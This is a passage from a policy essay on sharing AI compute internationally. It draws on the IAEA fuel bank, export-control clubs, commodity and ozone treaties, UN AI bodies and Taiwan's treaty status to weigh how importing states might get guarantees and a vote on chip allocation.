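The agency's fuel bank came much closer to Eisenhower's plan. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments would add $100 million. They did, and the United States gave nearly half of that. The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to refuel one large power reactor once.

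A state can buy from the bank if its supply has failed for reasons beyond its control, it cannot buy uranium on the market, and it has full safeguards with no unresolved doubts about its compliance. The IAEA's director general decides whether it qualifies. The state pays the market price and keeps the right to enrich uranium itself, which many developing countries had feared they would have to give up. When the IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, by 28 votes to none, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among the six members that abstained.

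No country is known to have used the bank, perhaps because its existence deters political cut-offs or simply because the commercial market works well. The bank protects countries against being refused fuel, but it does not help those that cannot afford a reactor.

### Did nuclear help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme or build a bomb, particularly if they also faced a military threat. He studied more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the risk. Fuhrmann argues that the help made a bomb cheaper and its success more likely, so leaders who felt threatened were more tempted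 to try. This weakens one selfish reason for suppliers to be generous with AI, the hope that help with civil technology will reliably keep states from seeking weapons.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that states which received more IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that produce and handle reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for the NPT bargain, because the agency that checks for weapons programmes may have helped a few of them.

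Other researchers dispute how much civil nuclear cooperation contributes to the spread of weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that states were more likely to acquire weapons after receiving "sensitive" help, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material or plants for enrichment and reprocessing. Kroenig doubts that ordinary civil cooperation has the same effect. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) concluded that the link between civil nuclear power and weapons is overstated. A power programme increases a country's technical ability, but it also brings in foreign inspectors and suppliers who may notice a secret weapons project, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

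These studies share two difficulties. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors, so the ambition may explain the help rather than the reverse. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this statistically, but nobody can observe a government's private intentions. Also, only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change the result. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell found that most of the factors researchers had proposed did little to predict which states would seek the bomb.

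The evidence does not show that sharing generally leads recipients to show restraint, but it suggests that the form of help matters. Giving a country access to a finished model is like selling it reactor fuel, while giving it 100,000 chips is closer to building it an enrichment plant. If Miller is right, supplies that continue year after year are the safest, because the supplier can see what happens and can stop, but they also make the recipient dependent on the supplier.

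### A gift that the giver can take back

The main objection to benefit-sharing is that the supplier states keep control. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, so the slave of a kind master is still unfree. A ministry in Jakarta with free use of an American model would be in a better position than a slave, since it could refuse the offer. But once hospitals and tax offices relied on the model, refusing the supplier's later demands would be hard. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sharing arrangement may start on good terms and become a means of coercion after the recipient has built its services around it. They add that a recipient that loses promised help may end up worse off than if it had never been offered any.

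Suppliers have cut off nuclear fuel before. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to the Tarapur power station, near Mumbai, for thirty years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress tightened the law on nuclear exports, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the contract in 1982. The United States also gave Iran a research reactor in 1967 but stopped supplying its fuel after the 1979 revolution. Argentina later provided some. When talks on a further foreign supply failed, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent in 2010, saying that the reactor needed it. Western governments suspected a pretext, but Iran had in fact been refused fuel.

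The United States had serious reasons in both cases, since India had exploded a nuclear device and Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. But it alone judged whether those reasons were sufficient, and it could have acted on weaker ones. Rented compute is easier to cut off than nuclear fuel, which stays in the reactor for a year or more after the last delivery.

Defenders of sharing can answer that every country depends on others. The Netherlands relies on American parts for ASML's machines and on American protection. Yet the Dutch government could hurt American chipmakers in return, which Malawi could not do. Much of the objection also doesn't apply to sharing open models, money and training, because nobody can take back a downloaded model or an engineer's education.

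### What a guarantee would have to contain

The better reply is that a legal entitlement differs from charity. A pensioner depends on the government for income, but officials who dislike how she votes cannot stop her pension. A guarantee of AI compute or model access for importing states would have to settle at least these points in advance.

- **The amount.** A fixed number of chips loses value as better ones appear, so the share should grow with the suppliers' own compute. Suppose, as before, that the suppliers hold 70 of the world's 100 units, and that the hundred poorest states hold 3 between them. If the suppliers reserved 5 per cent of their compute for those states, they would transfer 3.5 units. The poorest states would have more than twice as much compute as before, and the suppliers would still have 66.5 units.
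- **The conditions.** These should be public, the same for every recipient and limited to safety and diversion. They should not require a state to vote with the giver or to stop developing its own technology. Dennis and colleagues specifically warn against terms that forbid competing models or tie the recipient to one company's cloud.
- **The judge.** Somebody other than the giver must decide whether a state has broken the conditions. In 2007 the IAEA froze or limited nearly half of its technical projects in Iran after the UN Security Council had restricted such help. Iran objected, but it was facing a collective decision under a published resolution.
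- **The grounds for withdrawal.** A provider needs the power to stop a dangerous training run at once. It does not need the power to cut off a country's hospitals on the same day. Any wider suspension should require notice, and it should lapse unless the judge confirms it.
- **The money.** Contributions should be compulsory and follow a formula, as they do for IAEA inspections. Voluntary funds shrink when the givers lose interest.
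- **A reserve.** Nobody can store compute as the IAEA stores uranium, because chips age and an unused hour is lost. A compute bank would need running data centres, or contracts with them, in several countries.

If the reserve were a data centre in Kazakhstan full of Nvidia chips, it would still fall under the American foreign direct product rule, so BIS could interfere with it. The fuel bank's founders faced a similar problem. Uranium can leave Kazakhstan only through its neighbours, so the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China before it needed them. The reserve would need a standing American licence, written into a treaty or a statute so that officials could not cancel it by administrative decision.

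Such terms would partly address O'Keefe's worry about defection. A state that left the agreement would lose its rented compute and subsidised access to models, and it would have no donated chips to keep. Suppliers would still be protected against real breaches, but they could no longer invent one.

They would also have to give up leverage they now use for other purposes, so a guarantee will be much harder to obtain than aid. The fuel bank shows that Washington can accept the principle, since the US paid for a third of that reserve and an international official controls it. But the reserve holds a small amount of a material that several countries sell. The best AI chips have no other seller, so BIS would be giving away part of its power to refuse sales.

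## How could importing states get a say in who receives chips?

A guarantee of AI compute would be worth more to importing states if they had a say in its terms and in the licences that American officials now grant or refuse alone. The table lists five degrees of influence a government such as Malaysia's could have over those decisions.

| Degree | What it means | Does Malaysia have it? |
|---|---|---|
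| Notice and comment | It sees a rule and can send in its views | Yes, but after the November rule took effect |
| Consultation | Officials discuss a rule with it before deciding | Only if Washington chooses |
| Reasons and review | It can demand an explanation and have someone independent check it | No |
| Vote | It takes part in the decision and may lose | No |
| Veto | Nobody can decide without its agreement | No |

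BIS invites comments largely by choice. According to an older National Academies report, export control rules are exempt from the public participation that American law usually requires. The 2018 statute under which BIS works keeps that exemption. Malaysia's government can comment on the November rule on the same footing as any company. Morrison Foerster suggested that businesses comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds linked data centres together. A good comment might change details like these but is unlikely to take a country off the list.

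Consultation depends on how much Washington needs the other government. Dutch and Japanese officials negotiated before their countries adopted equipment controls, while Singapore's digital minister met the head of BIS the day after the bureau announced its rule. Pax Silica gives its members no vote on American rules, but it gives more governments regular contact with American diplomats. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that ten new partners, including the Netherlands, Argentina and Panama, joined Pax Silica in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories.

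Companies have stronger rights than governments in licensing. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must give the applicant its reasons and 20 days to reply. The applicant can appeal against a refusal, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs BIS, and the applicant is often the American seller, not the foreign buyer. Nobody can use this process to contest a regulation, so Malaysia can't use it to challenge its place on the list.

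### How exporters' clubs decide

Exporting states have long shared decisions with one another, though seldom with their customers. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom to coordinate their embargo on the Soviet bloc. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* describes it as a gentlemen's understanding among the NATO countries except Iceland, along with Japan and Australia. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed the agreement of all the others, so each had a veto, which the United States used most often. Requests for exceptions were common enough that the US Office of Technology Assessment tabulated the approved ones in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), with a separate table for computers.

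CoCom's decisions did not bind its members in international law. A paper declassified by the CIA notes that the unanimity rule strengthened the controls when members agreed, but let any one of them block the rest when their trade and security interests diverged. In the early 1980s Washington tried to give CoCom treaty status. According to *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, a 1984 press report, West European delegates warned that their parliaments would not approve a body that limited national sovereignty over exports, and the Americans dropped the idea. Even close allies with a veto would not accept as much outside control as the foreign direct product rule now imposes on Malaysian data centres.

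CoCom's members decided on 16 November 1993 to close it, and it disbanded the following March (Lipson 1999). The Clinton administration wanted a successor that would admit the countries CoCom had targeted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*. In July 1996, 33 states, including Russia, founded that successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

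Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each state alone decides on its own sales, so no member can veto another's exports. This helped some buyers, although they had no vote. American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure* reports that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of the licence applications for machine tools going to China, while European governments approved nearly all of theirs. The magazine serves American industry, which had reason to complain, but it is plausible that a Chinese factory turned down by Washington could buy in Europe. By contrast, a Malaysian company that Washington refuses advanced chips has no other supplier, because American law also covers the chips TSMC makes.

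The Wassenaar Arrangement describes itself as open to all states "on a global and non-discriminatory basis", but a new member must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, which rules out a country that only buys. None of the five countries that BIS listed in November 2026 is a member.

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has in effect blocked new Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies, including advanced chips. The other suppliers responded by coordinating controls through their own laws. Völkerrechtsblog says some analysts call this approach "Wassenaar-minus-one". In September 2024, for example, BIS restricted exports of quantum computers and some chip-making technology worldwide, but exempted countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

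Russia kept its veto but lost most of its influence, because the others could act without it. An importing state with a veto in a chip council would have the same problem unless the suppliers promised not to act alone. The 2024 exemption is a more modest precedent. A country can qualify by changing its own law, though BIS decides which laws are good enough.

### Treaties that gave the weaker side votes

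Commodity agreements come closest to giving buyers a say over supply. Under the International Tin Agreements, which ran from 1956 to 1985, producers such as Malaysia, Bolivia and Indonesia together held 1,000 votes, and consumers such as Britain and Japan held another 1,000. Each side divided most of its votes according to how much tin its members produced or consumed. Important decisions needed a majority on both sides. The agreements' council set a price range and ran a stockpile, buying tin when it was cheap and selling it when it was expensive. The council could also limit exports when the price fell, and consumers voted on those limits.

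In October 1985 the stock ran out of money, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The council had kept the price so high that Brazil, which was not a member, expanded its mines, and drinks companies switched to aluminium cans. The main problem was that the council could not control sellers who stayed outside, rather than that it split votes equally. That danger is smaller for AI chips, because nearly all the best ones depend on five states. But tin producers and consumers needed each other, whereas the United States needs Malaysian customers far less than they need chips.

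The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits by a vote that binds them all. At first the majority had to include parties responsible for at least half of total consumption, which favoured rich countries. In 1990 the parties agreed instead that, if they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting must approve, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. They have settled these changes by consensus, but each group knows that the other could block a vote.

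The parties also created a fund to cover developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries run it, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group. Industrialised countries have paid in more than $4 billion.

Rich countries accepted these terms largely because China and India would not join without help, and hundreds of millions of new refrigerators using the old chemicals would have undone everyone else's cuts. Importing states can't threaten to make their own advanced chips. Their nearest equivalent is the choice to let chips pass through to China or help stop them.

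The IAEA uses a third kind of vote. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members, mainly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22, with a share for each region. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. In practice the nuclear powers keep permanent seats, which Kumar criticizes in an essay for Völkerrechtsblog, but other states, including India, also hold designated seats year after year, and the nuclear powers can be outvoted. Russia and China voted against the Board's June 2025 finding against Iran, which passed by 19 votes to 3.

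The Board judges whether states comply with safeguards, but suppliers still decide which states to sell reactors to. A similar board for chips could judge whether Malaysia was doing enough to prevent diversion without deciding how many chips it received. Malaysia would benefit only if BIS promised to lift the licence requirement for countries that passed.

### A vote among forty-five states

A hypothetical chip council of five suppliers and forty importers meets to allocate chips. One proposal would reserve 20 per cent of advanced chips for importers. Two suppliers and thirty importers support it, while the ten richest importers would rather buy on the open market. A compromise would reserve 5 per cent for importers that accept inspections. A third proposal would suspend the allocation of an importer that the suppliers accuse of diversion.

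| Proposal | Suppliers in favour | Importers in favour | Consensus | Simple majority (23 of 45) | Double majority (3 of 5 and 21 of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve 20 per cent | 2 | 30 | Fails | Passes with 32 | Fails by one supplier |
| Reserve 5 per cent, with inspections | 4 | 24 | Fails | Passes with 28 | Passes |
| Suspend the accused importer | 5 | 16 | Fails | Fails with 21 | Fails by five importers |

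Under consensus, no proposal passes, because at least one state objects to each. Under a simple majority, the importers could pass anything they agreed on, even if all five suppliers voted against it, and the suppliers would probably leave. A double majority requires most suppliers and most importers to agree, which gives both sides bargaining power. Three suppliers can block the larger reserve, but they can't write the rules without at least 21 importers. The compromise is the only proposal that satisfies both sides.

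The result also depends on what happens when a proposal fails. If each supplier can then license sales as it likes, the importers gain nothing from being able to block proposals, because the suppliers can vote everything down and keep selling as before. If last year's allocation continues instead, the suppliers cannot cut the importers' share unless 21 importers agree. Importing states should therefore care at least as much about this default as about their number of votes.

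The United States might object that the other four suppliers could outvote it. If the council weighted suppliers' votes by their role in chipmaking, and the United States got more than half of those votes, it could block decisions by itself. Weighting importers' votes by purchases, as the tin council did, would favour India and the Gulf states over Kenya. Some theorists of democracy would defend giving more votes to states with more at stake, but Kenya's purchases are small partly because it is poor, so they do not show that it has little at stake.

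### What the United Nations offers so far

No UN body can allocate chips or review a refusal to sell them. The General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, and its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) keep both advisory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality. They publish a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together for up to two days a year.

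The Dialogue's official topics include capacity for high-performance computing in developing countries, but not chips or export controls. The Assembly confined both bodies to non-military matters. The United States defends its controls partly as a way to hold back China's military, so it could argue that they fall outside the Dialogue's scope.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries sent delegations. The United States took part only at working level, through a White House adviser. In a preliminary report presented there and summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent and China about 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The panel's chairs refused to make policy recommendations because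 they thought these would politicise the evidence.

Speakers in Geneva repeatedly raised compute but hardly mentioned chip controls, which do not come up in the automatic transcript of the session on unequal access, the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026). Pakistan's minister came close, calling for an end to the "you decide, we receive era". China's ambassador condemned "technological hegemony" and said that countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of his speech, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026), includes the remark about taking sides but leaves out "hegemony". Bangladesh's delegate asked for cheap compute for the poorest countries and a part in writing the rules. Lesotho's deputy minister thought that data was a bigger barrier than compute.

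Written statements also left out export controls. G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) asks for computing capacity, finance and technology transfer, and the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) objects to leaving AI governance to "a handful of large economies alone". The omission may be partly because BIS didn't list Malaysia, Brazil and the other three until four months later. Governments may also have preferred to raise the issue with Washington in private.

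The meeting produced no binding commitments. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the summary published by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, lists computing power among the "persistent divides". The summary also notes calls for more investment in computing power, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Investment could help Kenya buy chips, but it would not give Malaysia any influence over its licences.

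Governments could try to add chip controls to the Dialogue's agenda when it meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs are from Saint Kitts and Nevis and from South Korea, which is itself a supplier state. The Assembly has asked them to consult governments and agree on priority areas for international AI governance. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

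Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, and recommends smaller groups, including "compute coalitions" of countries that pool their computing resources. Importers might also bargain better with Washington if they pooled their purchases. China's new AI organisation also offers its members a seat, but none of its known founders is a supplier state, so they could not allocate the best chips.

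### Why would a supplier agree?

A single independent reviewer could examine the evidence of diversion if American officials object that sharing it with forty governments would endanger the spies and informants it often comes from. The UN already has such a reviewer, called an ombudsperson, for its sanctions on people linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. The Security Council created the post in 2009, after the European Union's highest court ruled that listed people had no fair chance to defend themselves. Some governments have agreed to show the ombudsperson confidential material. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions on that person end after 60 days, unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to keep them or a member refers the case to the Council. The United States accepted this arrangement for suspected terrorists, so it would struggle to argue that a similar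 review is impossible for a Malaysian telecoms company.

A council could also be too slow, because smugglers can set up new companies faster than it can meet. To avoid that delay, a supplier could act at once, with its measure lapsing unless a reviewer or council confirmed it within, say, 90 days. A government acting alone can be slow too. Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad for four years before BIS adopted its remote-access rule.

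Suppliers might also worry that governments which profit from diversion would vote to protect it. In the invented vote, 24 importers refused to suspend another importer. To avoid this, the council could let suppliers suspend an importer provisionally and have a reviewer decide whether the evidence justified it. It could also give votes only to states that enforce an export control law, and bar a state from voting on its own case.

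The hardest objection to answer is that the United States has no reason to give up power it already has. Under CoCom, Washington let its allies veto exceptions it wanted to make to the embargo, because the embargo would have failed if they had sold freely. Washington needs other governments less now that it applies the foreign direct product rule to chips.

Supplier states still need importing states' help after chips arrive, because someone in the country has to notice if the chips leave. In return for a share in decisions about who receives chips, importing states could promise to report arrivals, admit inspectors at short notice and prosecute companies that re-export chips illegally. Suppliers should get these promises in writing, because there is little evidence that a fairer regime alone would improve customs enforcement. Suppliers might also gain more from such a bargain now than later,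 if their lead in chips proves temporary.

### Which model asks least and gives most?

The table ranks six arrangements by how readily suppliers would accept them. The last column ranks them by how much importers would gain if suppliers kept to the terms. Both rankings are judgements.

| Arrangement, most acceptable to suppliers first | What importers would get | Rank by gain |
|---|---|---|
| Comments before a rule takes effect, with written replies | A chance to correct mistakes | 5 |
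| Membership of a consensus club like Wassenaar | A veto over common lists, but not over any supplier's refusal | 6 |
| A published standard, with an independent reviewer | A way off the list, and a remedy against arbitrary refusals | 4 |
| A board like the IAEA's, which judges compliance | Votes on who meets the standard | 3 |
| A double majority on allocations, with last year's as the default | Joint control over the amounts | 2 |
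| One vote for each state | Control over the suppliers | 1 |

The independent reviewer would give importing states the most relative to what suppliers would have to concede. Washington could still refuse chips to China and set the standard for other countries, but it would have to apply that standard to Brazil and Malaysia as written. Importers would have no say in the standard itself, so this falls short of the participation Kumar asks for. A compliance board would give them some of that participation, and Washington has some reason to accept one if the same treaty let its inspectors into data centres they cannot enter today.

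A double majority on chip allocations is much further off. Industrialised countries accepted one in the ozone treaty when China and India could have ruined the treaty by staying out. Importing states would have comparable leverage only if several large ones jointly refused to police chip diversion, and so far each has made its own arrangements with Washington.

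## Can Taiwan be a party to an international agreement on AI compute?

Any council that allocated chips or limited compute would have to decide whether to admit Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the best AI chips. Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026) reports that only 12 governments have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. None of the other four supplier states does. China claims the island as its territory and opposes any act that implies that Taiwan is a state.

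Taiwan has formal diplomatic relations with 12 states, according to Focus Taiwan's *New trade office launched to boost public-private ties* (2026): three Pacific island countries, seven in Latin America and the Caribbean, Eswatini and the Vatican. China does not let its diplomatic partners have formal ties with Taipei, according to the Associated Press' *Paraguay’s president visits Taiwan as pressure from China grows* (2026). A government that recognised Taiwan to sign a chip treaty with it would probably lose its embassy in Beijing.

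Leaving Taiwan out of the treaty would make it much harder to check how many chips members have. Suppose factories make 6 million AI chips in a year and members declare 5.6 million in their data centres. Inspectors with both figures can see that 400,000 chips are missing. If they don't know how many chips left the factories, they have to trust the declarations. It would be worse still if the treaty barred exports of chip-making equipment to non-members, because ASML could not service Taiwan's plants, which supply everyone else.

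### What did Resolution 2758 settle?

In 1949 the government of the Republic of China lost a civil war and retreated to Taiwan, but it kept China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. On 25 October that year, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution recognised the representatives of the People's Republic as the only legitimate representatives of China and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, the president in Taipei, but does not mention Taiwan.

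Beijing holds that the resolution settled Taiwan's status as part of China. The government that the Assembly expelled had claimed to rule all of China, including Taiwan, and the Assembly did not adopt an American proposal to seat both governments. Xi Jinping also told Donald Trump in a November 2025 phone call that Taiwan's return to China was an important part of the post-war order, according to Xinhua's *Xi talks with Trump over phone* (2025). The Allies declared in 1943 that Japan must return the island to the Republic of China, but in the 1951 peace treaty Japan gave up Taiwan without naming a recipient.

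American officials, the European Parliament and the Australian Senate have all said that Resolution 2758 decided only who represents China at the UN. The text supports them, and the Assembly has no general power to award territory. But UN officials have followed Beijing's reading. In 2007 Taiwan ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women and sent the ratification document to the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon. His office returned it, citing the resolution.

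Taiwan's allies call for its inclusion in the UN every year. In September 2026, the UN envoys of five of them wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres (Focus Taiwan, *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations*, 2026). Days later, the leaders of Paraguay, Eswatini and Palau made the same request in their speeches to the General Assembly (Focus Taiwan, *Paraguay, Eswatini, Palau advocate for Taiwan's inclusion in UN*, 2026). Taiwan also founded the World Alliance for Disaster Management that month, which President Lai Ching-te called the first intergovernmental body Taiwan had established in 55 years (Huljak, *A table, not a seat*, 2026). Taiwan can evidently start an organisation, but one for compute would need members that avoid official ties with Taipei.

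### Who may sign a treaty?

A treaty's depositary is the government or official that keeps the original text and receives the ratifications. When a treaty is open to "all States", the depositary may have to judge whether a would-be member is a state. Since 1973 the UN Secretary-General has followed the General Assembly's practice on this question and asked for its opinion in cases of doubt. The Assembly does not treat Taiwan as a state, so a compute treaty open to "all States" with the Secretary-General as depositary would exclude it.

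The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided part of this problem by naming three depositaries, in Washington, London and Moscow, so that a government could sign in any of those capitals where it was recognised. The Republic of China ratified the treaty in Washington in January 1970. The United States still regards Taiwan as bound by it, although the UN does not include Taiwan in its count of 191 parties.

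An entity can have legal obligations without being generally recognised as a state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only treaties between states, but it says agreements with "other subjects of international law" may be binding. A public promise can also bind its maker. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had to keep its promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France was a recognised state, though, and the court has never applied that ruling to a government in Taiwan's position. The larger obstacle is political, because other governments have to be willing to accept a promise from Taipei.

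Beijing could claim that its signature covers Taiwan, because a treaty normally applies to the whole territory of each party and Beijing counts Taiwan as part of its own. An American appeals court considered a similar claim in 1999, in a dispute over a package lost on its way from Taiwan to California, and held that China's membership of a convention on air transport did not bind Taiwan. Beijing also could not send an inspector into a TSMC plant in Hsinchu, so it would be making promises about factories it doesn't control. But it could still insist that any other inspector needed its permission. The drafters could avoid that argument by applying the treaty to plants listed in an annex, without saying whose territory they stand on.

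### Three names that Beijing has lived with

The WTO admits states and any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy. Taiwan applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1990 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, the islands it governs. In 1992 the members agreed that China should join first and that Taiwan's title would have no implications for sovereignty. China joined in December 2001 and Taiwan three weeks later. Taiwan votes in the WTO and can bring cases there, and it has won rulings against Canada and Indonesia. A chip treaty on this model would give Taiwan the same rights as any other supplier.

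Taiwan joined Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), which calls its members "economies", in 1991. It takes part under the name Chinese Taipei, according to UA.News' *Taiwan to send Acer founder Stan Shih to APEC summit*. It does not send its president to summits, and no APEC member has formal relations with it. Its participation depends partly on the host. Taiwan boycotted the 2001 summit in China after a disagreement over whom it could send, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China's harder stance toward Taiwan may impact 'equal participation'* (2025). In the same article, Taiwan's foreign minister accused China, the host for 2026, of breaking a written promise of equal participation.

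Beijing said that Chinese Taipei could attend the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen if it followed the "one-China principle" and APEC practice. Taipei replied that its attendance had nothing to do with that principle and asked for a written guarantee. The Straits Times' *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy* (2026) adds that China emailed the invitation instead of having an official deliver it. Still, Taiwanese ministers had already attended APEC meetings in China that year without incident. Taiwan's envoy, Acer founder Stan Shih, flew to Shenzhen after telling reporters that Taiwan was an indispensable partner in the AI industry (The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members*). Each government could attend while giving its own explanation for Taiwan's presence. But APEC makes no binding rules, so its model is better suited to discussing chips than to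 limiting them.

The fisheries commission for the Western and Central Pacific makes binding rules. Taiwan has one of the world's largest tuna fleets, and catch limits would do little if its boats ignored them. The commission's founding convention, signed in 2000, therefore lets a "fishing entity" such as Taiwan agree in writing to follow its rules and then take part in the commission's decisions. Either side can take a dispute to binding arbitration. New Zealand is the depositary, so Taiwan did not have to send anything to the UN. China belongs to the same commission.

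Negotiators could copy the "fishing entity" model from fisheries treaties almost directly by letting any "chip-producing entity" accept the treaty. Taiwan's participation would also depend on where they put the treaty's organisation. The Indian Ocean tuna commission belongs to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and Taiwan's officials can attend its meetings only as invited experts. China and many importing states want AI governance inside the UN, where each state has a vote. A compute agreement there would probably exclude Taiwan, though it would give importing states such as Kenya a voice.

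### Inspectors without membership

On 6 December 1971 the United States, the Republic of China and the IAEA signed an agreement under which the agency inspects nuclear material in Taiwan. Three days later the agency's board recognised Beijing as the only government entitled to represent China. Taiwan lost its membership, but the inspections have continued to this day. The agency lists the island as "Taiwan, China" and treats its dealings there as non-governmental. Beijing joined the agency in 1984 and has tolerated the arrangement.

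Nuclear inspections in Taiwan are the closest precedent for inspecting chip plants, and they show that inspectors can work for half a century in a place whose government isn't a member of their agency. But the inspectors did not stop Taiwan from trying to build a bomb. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant, defected to the United States with evidence of secret weapons work. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Taiwan also gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel under a nuclear trade agreement with the United States that took effect in 2014.

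Taiwan complies with IAEA inspections but has no vote in the agency. Its government did sign the 1971 agreement, but that government was a dictatorship under martial law, so its signature is weak evidence of what people in Taiwan wanted.

### Outside the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is open to all states and has the UN Secretary-General as its depositary. Taiwan cannot join it. The convention also restricts trade with non-members to push them to join. Since April 2000, it has barred members from trading the chemicals in its second schedule with non-members. These include thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. Members can still sell non-members the more common chemicals in the third schedule, but the buyer has to certify how it will use them.

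These rules burden Taiwanese companies even though Taiwan says it follows the convention voluntarily. Egypt could avoid the same burden by joining. The penalty serves no purpose for Taiwan, which is willing to join but is not eligible under the convention.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals restricts trade with non-members, but its parties can exempt a state that they find to be in full compliance. The word "state" would cause trouble for Taiwan, which phased out the main chemicals under its own laws without being a party. A compute treaty could avoid this problem by exempting any "producer" that passed inspection.

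### Taiwan in the dispute over chip controls

As a WTO member, Taiwan asked on 3 January 2023 to join the consultations in DS615, China's complaint against the American chip controls. WTO rules let a member join if it has a substantial trade interest and the government facing the complaint agrees. Taiwan cited its chip industry's 26 per cent share of world semiconductor revenue in 2021 and its close trade ties with the United States.

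María Pagán, the American ambassador to the WTO, accepted the request on 9 February. In her letter, Pagán (2023), she added that accepting it did not affect the American position that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. She addressed Taiwan's mission by its full customs-territory name and sent a copy to China's ambassador. USTR calls the same member "Chinese Taipei" on its website.

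Taiwan thus gained a recognised but modest place in a dispute between the United States and China over products that its own factories make. A member that joins consultations can take part in the talks but does not become a party to the case, and this case has not gone beyond consultations. Taiwan's request also didn't show which side it favoured. Its companies lose Chinese customers because of the American rules, but its government has since restricted some of the same customers itself.

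### Taiwan's own export controls

In June 2025 Taiwan added 601 foreign organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies now need a government permit to sell them controlled goods. The listing changed little for TSMC's most advanced products, which American rules already kept from Huawei, but it gave Taiwan's own officials a legal basis for acting against smaller suppliers of materials, equipment and engineering services.

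Taiwan's plan to restrict chip exports to South Africa had a different purpose. South Africa has had no formal relations with Taiwan since 1998, but it let Taiwan keep a liaison office in Pretoria. It later told Taiwan to move the office out of the capital, and in July 2025 it reclassified it as a commercial office. On 23 September, Taiwan announced that companies would need approval to export 47 chip-related products to South Africa, starting 60 days later. It said South Africa's conduct had harmed Taiwan's national and public security. Two days later it suspended the plan, saying South Africa had agreed to talk.

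Taiwan wanted to punish South Africa's government over the status of an office. Nobody had accused South African buyers of misusing chips or passing them on. In Taiwan's defence, South Africa was changing a long-standing arrangement, most likely to please Beijing, and a government with so few embassies has few other ways to respond. But a car-parts factory in Durban would have had as much reason to complain about Taiwan as a hospital in São Paulo has to complain about BIS.

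Importing states therefore have their own reason to want Taiwan to join an agreement. If Taiwan joined a treaty that allowed members to refuse exports only for diversion or danger, South Africa could challenge a measure like this one. Unless it joins, Taiwan's only obligations on chip exports come from the WTO, where it could invoke the security exception as the United States does.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

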